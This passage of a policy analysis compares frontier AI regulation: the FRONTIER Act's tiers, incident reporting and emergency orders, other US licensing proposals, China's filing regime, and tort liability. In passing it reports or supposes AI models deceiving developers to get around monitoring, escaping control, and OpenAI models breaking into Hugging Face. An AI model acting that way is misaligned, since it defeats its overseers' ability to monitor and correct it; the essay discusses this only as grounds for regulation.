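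Every frontier developer would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would probably count if they were above the compute threshold. Members of the public could also report incidents, which might help reveal those at a company that no official was watching.

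A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it decides whether to use a model internally. The company would send the Under Secretary a summary of its internal risks about every three months, and an outside auditor would check each year whether it had followed its framework. The company would also have to register, name its main owners and appear on a public list. Operating a frontier model without registering would cost $10,000 a day.

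Fines for breaking the other rules on reports, frameworks and audits are heavier than the states', at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a full year would cost $365 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's current annual sales. But these fines apply to all three tiers, whereas the state laws fine only large developers.

### A laboratory that sells nothing

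A company has to meet both financial tests to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but had no sales would therefore have the same duties as one that had spent $100 million.

This improves on the June draft, whose $50 million revenue test would have excluded such a laboratory altogether. The draft's large tier started at $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the draft, had warned that the revenue test would let rich companies with nothing to sell yet escape the law, and named Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI.

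The July bill puts that kind of laboratory in the lowest tier, where it has few duties if it does not release its model. It does not have to publish a model report, because it has released nothing. Nor does it have to write a framework, undergo an audit, provide quarterly summaries or register. It would have to report an incident, but until then officials might not know that it had trained a frontier model. Under Biden's 2023 order, they would have learned of the training run in advance.

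The revenue test makes a difference only for organisations that have already spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Any of them could afford an auditor, though a research institute living on donations may have less to spare than a company with revenue. The best argument for the test is that a company without customers cannot expose millions of people to a faulty or easily misused product, but its models can still be stolen or escape its control.

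The spending test is much easier to defend. If the cost of 10^26 operations falls below $20 million in a few years, an insurance company with billions in revenue might use that much compute to train a model for its own paperwork, and the spending test would exempt it from the audit. Dropping the $50 million revenue test but keeping the spending test would therefore cover the rich laboratory without adding many harmless companies.

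The same problem appears at a higher tier. A company that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned $4 billion would not need a licensed verifier, even if it had the best model in the world.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, any of the thresholds by regulation. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

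There are reasonable arguments for this. Inflation and cheaper chips push more companies over a fixed threshold. A small company can plan around a threshold that officials cannot suddenly lower. Many members of Congress would want to vote before an agency starts regulating a new group of companies.

The bill asks the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, but these usually justify lowering the compute threshold rather than raising it. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, it makes sense to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could reach that conclusion in a review and publish it, but would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models that fall below it.

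Congress could keep most of the protection for small companies by allowing reductions only for the lowest tier. A company brought in by a reduction would have to write a report for each model and disclose serious incidents, which costs little. The requirements for audits and verifiers would still depend on the money tests.

### The newcomer below the line

The forty-person company that matches the leader using 4 × 10^24 operations would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. In that respect the bill is no worse than the state laws, but two other provisions would put the company in an odd position.

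The bill would stop states from filling the gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the clause overriding state law is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It counts anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer, with no minimum size. California's legislature expected that it might one day need a law for dangerous models from smaller companies, but under this clause it could not require even incident reports from them.

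States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the people who use AI, but they could not fill the gap left by the federal compute threshold. This limit has no expiry date. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the July version, praising its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

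The argument for preemption is that a developer should not have to write four versions of the same safety plan. That is a fair complaint from a company with federal duties, but it does not justify blocking states from regulating companies that have none.

The other odd provision concerns emergency powers, which the bill would restrict only for frontier developers.

### Emergency orders with rules

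The FRONTIER Act would set rules for the kind of emergency action that Commerce improvised against Anthropic in June 2026. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe using the same casualty and dollar thresholds as California's SB 53.

An order would go through these steps:

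1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. It has to state the conditions for lifting it.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the evidence and carry the burden of proof.
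4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer could challenge a final order in court, but could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before Anthropic could challenge them on any other grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead require officials to go to court within 72 hours. The longer period has some merit, because a judge can do little to resolve a technical dispute until both sides have run tests. But the official who holds the hearing is either the Secretary or someone who works for the Secretary, so 45 days is a long time to wait for an independent opinion.

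These orders would still work if the industry's leader changed, because they apply to any frontier developer, including one with no revenue. They also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continues. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by selling the model to a sister company or distilling it under a new name. It might not cover researchers who moved to another employer, as Inflection's did.

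An order would do little about an open-weight model that is already public, because it would not bind someone who had downloaded a copy and had no connection with the developer. A foreign developer that served American customers would probably be in scope, but might be able to dispute its tier, because AI spending counts only if the company pays it "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries, so Alibaba could argue that salaries paid in Hangzhou are excluded.

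The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, but the company could sue on the grounds that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

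None of this protects the forty-person newcomer. Its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. But the ban on other methods would not apply either, so Commerce could send it the same kind of export letter it sent to Anthropic. The smallest company would have the weakest legal protection, and officials would have to improvise in the case they were least prepared for.

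### Licensed verifiers

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A very large developer's verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill calls these verifiers independent verification organisations, and the Under Secretary would license them.

A verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on risks from public and internal models. The company would have 14 days to say how it would act on any recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether it considered the response adequate. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, so apart from these emergency reports, the verifier's influence would come mainly from publicity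 and the government's attention.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could update their tests as models change, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. A verifier that had worked with several developers might also recognise a new leader's weaknesses faster than a small government office could.

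The standard is vague, though. A company passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both. The company also chooses and pays its verifier, which could tempt the verifier to be lenient. The bill tries to limit this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so careless work would carry less financial risk than it does for most professionals.

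Developers also can't hire a verifier until one has been licensed. If the act passed on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. If the first verifier with room for a client got its licence at the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. The delay would be the same whichever company was leading.

### A simpler test and a federal examiner

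Americans for Responsible Innovation published its alternative in August 2026. The proposal would cover any developer that had trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would have one tier and no revenue test.

| Rule | Established leader | Funded laboratory with no sales | Cheap newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
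| Great American AI Act, June draft | Large developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Very large developer | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The table assumes that the leader has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The blueprint covers the laboratory because its first model alone cost $150 million to train.

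Under the blueprint, the government would at first examine every covered developer, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers could later take over part of the work in any field of risk where officials had certified that enough verifiers were available. A standing team would watch each company's safety practices, on the model of the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Starting with government examiners would avoid the FRONTIER Act's wait for a first licensed verifier, but the government would have to hire many scarce experts quickly.

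Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days. These reports might reveal a runaway lead inside a company before it appeared in public rankings.

The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and could raise or lower it. In time, it should define frontier models by what they can do. This would be a real improvement on a threshold that can only rise, but it would not be enough to cover the newcomer that spent only $6 million on training. That is below the $100 million spending test, which the blueprint does not propose to review regularly. To cover every dangerous model, the regulator would need to drop the spending test for developers that passed a capability threshold.

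The $100 million figure is high enough to leave almost every start-up and university alone, and so far below what the leading companies spend that nobody would need to argue about whether those companies qualify. The Act would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force legislators to review the thresholds.

### The November and December proposals

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision keeps the independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. They focus on what covered companies would have to do and give no new figures for the tiers. The important change they report for smaller developers is that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, so a state could again write rules for a company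 below the federal threshold.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers for "frontier labs", but gives no compute or spending threshold. Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

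The duties would be heavier than in either version of the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The testing would therefore cover a leading developer that never releases its best model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of automated research.

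Because these duties are so heavy, setting the threshold too low or too high would do more damage. A harmless company would have government staff in its offices, or an uncovered rival could keep advancing while its competitors slowed down. The draft also delays most measures for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. For the delayed measures, a definition of a frontier developer written in early 2027 would first apply in the second half of 2028, and California's SB 1047 showed that such a definition can look outdated within weeks.

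### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

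The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so the Act's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it and choose between the July thresholds and new ones. The White House was already moving on one part of the Act, outside safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

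## Licensing: American proposals and China's filing requirement

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could train and sell a model as long as it filed the required reports, unless officials intervened. Licensing reverses that default by making the activity illegal until a regulator permits it. A six-month backlog at the regulator would therefore delay developers waiting for a licence, but not those who only had to file reports.

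A licence also makes it easier to notice a company nobody was watching, because customers, app stores and cloud providers can ask to see it. Under a reporting requirement, usually only the agency that should have received a report can tell that it is missing.

A law can require a licence for a company, a training run, a model's release or a public service. A company licence resembles a bank's charter, in that officials assess the organisation and can later bar it from the business. A training licence is required before the model exists, so it can cover a developer that never sells anything, but officials have only plans and forecasts to assess. A release licence lets officials test the finished model, but they never review a model that stays inside the company. A public service licence covers a particular chatbot or app, so a company could need permission for its chatbot but not for posting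 the same model's weights online.

### The American idea in 2023

On 16 May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

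In 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI, then the leading developer, wanted to make things harder for its competitors. Its later reversal counts against that theory, because OpenAI was still among the companies that a licensing barrier would have protected in 2025. The reversal fits better with Washington's turn against regulation.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) discussed licensing more fully that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. For enforcement, they considered both giving a supervisor power to punish violations and licensing frontier models.

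"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined a frontier model by the dangerous abilities it might have, which nobody can observe before training it. The paper suggested a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a simple substitute, three months before Biden's order used the same number. A licensing rule with that threshold would miss a newcomer that built a dangerous model with less computation, just as a reporting rule would.

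### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework in September 2023 under which an independent body would license developers of models like GPT-4. Two years later they introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

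A developer would have to take part as soon as it took steps to start the training run. It would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. It could not release the model, even as a free download, unless it had complied. The penalty for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

The department would test how likely a model was to deceive its operators, escape their control or help a foreign enemy build weapons, and then give the developer a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could start selling a model the next day even if its results were alarming. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, accurately describes the bill's purpose as "real transparency". The bill is closer to compulsory registration, with a ban on releasing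 unregistered models, than to a licence.

Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options as drastic as nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) because it would build institutions that could support stricter rules later.

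The bill has no revenue test, so it would cover the well-funded laboratory with no sales that the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves alone. It would also give officials access to models that a company keeps internal, since the duty to take part doesn't depend on release. It still wouldn't cover the low-cost newcomer. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

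The minimum fine is poorly designed for small organisations. It is trivial for Anthropic, but in 20 days it would use up a full year's revenue for a company that brings in $20 million a year. As of February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as proposed. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

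### The Hassabis plan

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a trigger based on benchmark scores rather than computation or money in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and keep updating them as AI improved. Any model that scored above the thresholds would be a frontier model, and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab".

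At first, these developers would voluntarily share models with the body for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, and might check whether a model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal officials would oversee it, but AI companies would probably provide most of its money. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Frontier labs would help design the first tests, and later the body would write its own and keep the questions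 secret from developers.

Of the American proposals with a definite trigger, Hassabis's is best suited to a newcomer that spends little. A forty-person company whose model matched the leader's would reach the benchmark scores no matter how little it had spent. But the company would have to run the benchmarks to know this, and Hassabis doesn't explain how the body would learn of a company that never ran them. Officials could test the public version soon after launch if the company sold access to its model, but that would be too late if it had published the weights, because others could already have copied them.

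Secret questions are useful in the safety tests, but they are a problem in the benchmarks that decide which developers are covered, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. The body could publish those benchmarks and keep only the safety tests secret. Most developers would have a reason not to stay exempt by holding down their published scores, since high scores help sell models and Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige.

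Hassabis's plan does less about a leader that keeps its best model internal. The mandatory test would apply to deployment in the American market, so a model used only by the developer's own staff would probably never be subject to it. He suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, but he does not say what would trigger it or whether a developer could refuse.

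Models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this avoids the charge that established companies use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. That is true for start-ups that stay behind, but one that catches up would lose the exemption just when its rivals have the most to gain from a delay. Those rivals would also have helped to pay for the body and write its first tests.

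According to Axios, rivals Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan. Altman's support was not quite a return to his 2023 position, because the review would be voluntary at first. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of anything like licensing, told people that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune also cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering its own similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

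Hassabis had briefed the administration beforehand and wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That would leave little time to recruit examiners from outside the companies they would examine.

### How filing works in China

Since 15 August 2023, China has had a system close to licensing for generative AI services offered to the public in the mainland. Under the rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

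That phrase is vague, but officials apply it even to ordinary chatbots and image generators. It sets no minimum for computation, revenue or staff. A provider can be an organisation or an individual, so a two-person start-up with a public chatbot must file, as Alibaba does.

Most of the procedure isn't in the measures. A pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. The lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted, and the process kept changing, but it usually went like this:

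1. The company files its algorithm in an older national register, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public generative service, it makes a second filing. The documents include a security self-assessment, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives provincial officials test accounts so that they, or possibly contractors, can try the model before launch.
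4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times.

The provincial office sends the filing to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a number for each service that passes, according to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

Scholars disagree about whether China's filing requirement counts as licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies merely had to register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's account. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time resubmitting, and it can't launch during that time.

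According to the law firm Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, regulators in Chongqing also ordered several services that had not filed to stop in the first half of 2024. One was run by a small studio and offered access to ChatGPT.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 completed it in September and October, about two a day. The total was 64 in December 2023, according to China Daily, and 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

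A company that connects its app to a model someone else has already filed can use a quicker local registration instead. Another 955 apps and features had done so by the end of October. They have to prominently display the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number, so users and competitors can spot an app without a number.

### DeepSeek on the list

This system covered DeepSeek without a special rule, as the company had offered a public chat service since late 2023. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepSeek* records that the web version was censored to comply with Chinese regulations. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek among the services filed by 31 March 2025, ten weeks after the release of R1.

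DeepSeek did not stand out among the filings. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools in the old and new registers by April 2025, including three from DeepSeek and 66 from Alibaba. Trivium thought it "highly possible" that another DeepSeek was on the list, unnoticed. The names of 971 tools included "large model", but Trivium suspected that most of these were lightly adapted copies of models like DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

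Other official records were no more helpful. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* argues that government recognition was an early sign of DeepSeek's promise, noting that a ministry certified a company in the same group as a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. But by the foundation's own figures, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province alone had that certificate in 2023, so it would not have helped a regulator much in narrowing the search for the next leader.

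A register alone therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives officials a company's name and address, but they still need test results to see which of a thousand filings deserves their attention. The Chinese system includes testing before launch, but most of that testing has other purposes.

### What the Chinese examination is for

The measures require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Every insider Bit Wise interviewed expected the official tests to focus on content. A technical document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 risks to check for, including bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also gives guidance on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

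Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the Chinese government's top priority is controlling information and that providers have lighter upfront duties for other risks. A new developer's chatbot could pass China's filing review because it avoids forbidden subjects, even though it might be very good at finding weaknesses in a power company's network.

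The same access could support a serious safety test, since Chinese officials already have accounts on unreleased services and can keep a service offline until its developer fixes a problem. That power is also the best reason to be wary of copying the system. Under a vague standard, it lets officials decide what a model may tell people, and a rival party inherits it when governments change. An American licensing law would need to specify a narrow list of dangers that justify refusing a licence and allow a quick appeal to a court.

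### Models outside the filing rule

The measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could use a far stronger model internally for years without filing it. Guantao's lawyers read the current rules as requiring neither filing nor registration for a purely internal system.

Open weights are a second gap. DeepSeek censored its web chat, but its early downloadable models were unrestricted, according to Timelines Wiki. The filing rule covers the public service, so it doesn't apply to someone who downloads the weights in another country and runs them privately. The measures also let the Chinese regulator arrange technical action against services provided from abroad. That keeps a leading foreign developer's chatbot away from Chinese users but doesn't change how the developer built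 it.

In October 2026 China began a separate check on model releases abroad. According to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registrations covering the open-source release and overseas licensing of their models. MiniMax also registered some models it had not yet released. A week earlier the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The check could give officials notice before a Chinese developer publishes a leading model, though its aim is largely to keep sensitive technology in the country.

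The table compares the three regimes in the cases where they differ most. The row for Hassabis assumes that his test has become mandatory.

| | Leader's unreleased model | Cheap newcomer's public chatbot | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer must disclose it on request | Not covered | Disclosure before release, if above 10^26 operations |
| Hassabis plan | No required test | Must pass before release in the US | Must pass before release in the US |
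| China's filing rule | Not covered | Must file before launch | Must file only if offered as a public service |

### Whether a licence decides who leads

A licensing rule meant to work whichever developer leads could help determine the leader, because the fixed cost of an application weighs most on small companies. A licence that cost $5 million to obtain would take about 0.3 percent of the yearly research budget of the funded laboratory in the comparison of state laws, which spends $1.5 billion, but about 17 percent of the forty-person newcomer's $30 million research budget.

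The best evidence comes from medicine, where American companies have for decades needed permission to sell new drugs. In 1962 Congress began requiring drugmakers to prove that a drug worked. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that research productivity then fell drastically at smaller drug companies, while larger ones gained sales because they had less competition.

Delay can matter as much as cost. Under the Hassabis plan a developer might wait 30 days, more than half the time that a leading model typically stays first on Epoch AI's index. An equal wait for every developer wouldn't change the order in which their models appear, but reviewers tend to be slower with unfamiliar products. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than the first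 company to follow it. A newcomer that took the lead with an unfamiliar training method would be in the same position as that first company.

The comparison with medicine probably overstates the problem for AI. Most of the cost of getting a drug approved comes from years of clinical trials, and a 30-day model review is unlikely to include anything that slow. The funded laboratory spent $150 million on one training run, so a $5 million application would add about 3% to that cost. The application would add a larger percentage for a company that reaches the frontier cheaply.

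China's experience is mildly reassuring. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and described the industry as a free-for-all. Trivium estimated that about 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the public by April 2025. DeepSeek rose under these rules, so they don't keep every newcomer out.

But the authorities publish only successful filings, and nobody knows how many companies gave up. Bit Wise suggests that the process may push some to sell to businesses or launch abroad first. Foreign companies held 0.5% of the registrations in Trivium's data. The filing rule is only part of the reason, since OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, but a Chinese developer faces less foreign competition at home than it would in an open market.

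### Lighter ways to ask permission

Regulators in other industries have reduced these burdens. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. It also aims to review the most promising drugs in six months instead of the usual ten. An AI regulator could likewise test a newcomer's first model for free and give it the same deadline as a Google model.

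Tiers can help more than fast tracks because they take low-risk products out of the slow process. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict class. More companies entered those markets, and invention increased most among small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise. This evidence supports light rules for products that regulators already understand, but they may not understand the first model to take the lead using a new method.

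China's quick registration for apps that use an already filed model is a tier of this kind. According to Bit Wise, one lawyer said in 2024 that the national regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting full reviews to riskier models.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed an even lighter requirement in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would confidentially report a large model's size, training methods, data and known abilities to the government. The agency would not have to judge whether the model is safe, so it could process registrations quickly and would have less chance to favour particular developers. For the same reason, registration alone would not stop the release of a dangerous model.

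The two approaches would work well together. Every developer above about 10^24 operations could register before release and submit scores on a few public benchmarks, which would take a small company days rather than months. Only a model scoring close to the leaders would need permission. Officials would then learn of the forty-person newcomer before it published anything, and hundreds of ordinary developers would not have to wait for an examination.

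Congress would still have to decide what happens if the examiners miss their deadline. Automatic approval after 30 days would protect a newcomer from a slow or hostile office, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because the office was busy. One compromise is to make approval automatic unless the examiners have recorded specific evidence of danger, such as a test in which the model helped someone design a pathogen. The developer could then challenge that finding in court.

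## Liability: making whoever causes harm pay

Licensing is meant to stop a dangerous model before it reaches anyone, whereas liability lets someone harmed by a model ask a court to make the developer pay. In the United States, most such claims come under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for wrongful injury. Ball, who co-wrote the entity-based proposal, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a law provides otherwise.

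Liability seems well suited to an industry whose leader may change, because nobody has to list companies, count operations or guess how much the next leader will spend. If a forty-person company's model wrecks a hospital's equipment, the hospital can sue on the same terms as if Google had built the model, even if no official has ever heard of the company. The prospect of paying damages should also make developers more careful, and they usually know more about their models' dangers than a regulator does.

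But liability only works this way if the injured person can prove a case and the developer has the money to pay.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, and that this failure caused the harm. Causation can be difficult to prove. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous medical advice after its developer skipped a round of safety tests. The claimant must show both that the advice caused the injury and that the skipped tests would probably have led the developer to fix or withhold the model.

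Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that American judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In one well-known case, a federal appeals court let the finder of fact infer that a careless act had caused an accident because the act had made that kind of accident more likely.

Negligence law also covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an AI sales agent swindled a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless it had been. Ramakrishnan wants judges to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

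Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. In American law it applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The claimant has to show that the activity qualifies and that it caused the harm. Courts have generally refused to extend this rule to companies that sell dangerous things for other people to use. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law also excludes any activity in common use. As Ramakrishnan notes, this exclusion will make the rule harder to apply to AI as dangerous abilities spread. A court might treat the first company's release of a model that can design a pathogen as abnormal, but not the fifth's. A legislature could avoid this problem by specifying in a statute which abilities trigger strict liability.

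Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. When the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts also expect proof that a safer design was available, which brings the claim close to negligence. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A federal trial court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025, but no state court has clearly resolved the question for software.

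Product liability also requires a sale or some other distribution, so it doesn't cover a stolen model or one that escapes during internal tests. Negligence can cover both, so if the leading developer keeps its best model internal, people harmed by that model would have to rely mainly on negligence. Even then, a company that suffered only financial loss from an escaped model's hacking might not have a claim.

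### The company that cannot pay

A company is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has only $30,000 to lose, and will take precautions as if the damage were that small. They may also take up a risky activity they would avoid if they had to bear its full cost.

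For an AI developer that cares only about money, the value of a precaution under strict liability is roughly:

V = Δp × min(L, A)

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of an accident, L is the harm the accident would cause, and A is the developer's assets. Suppose the harm is $50 billion and a precaution cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $50 million to a company that can pay in full, but only $0.5 million to a company with $500 million in assets. If it costs $5 million, the richer company will buy it and the poorer one won't, although it would benefit society equally at either company.

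If the forty-person newcomer had $30 million in assets, the same precaution would be worth $30,000 to it. Liability therefore works least well for a newcomer like this. The law covers the company from its first day, which most thresholds in American bills would not, but gives it very little reason to be careful. If the lead passed from Google to such a company, the deterrent would shrink even though the law had not changed.

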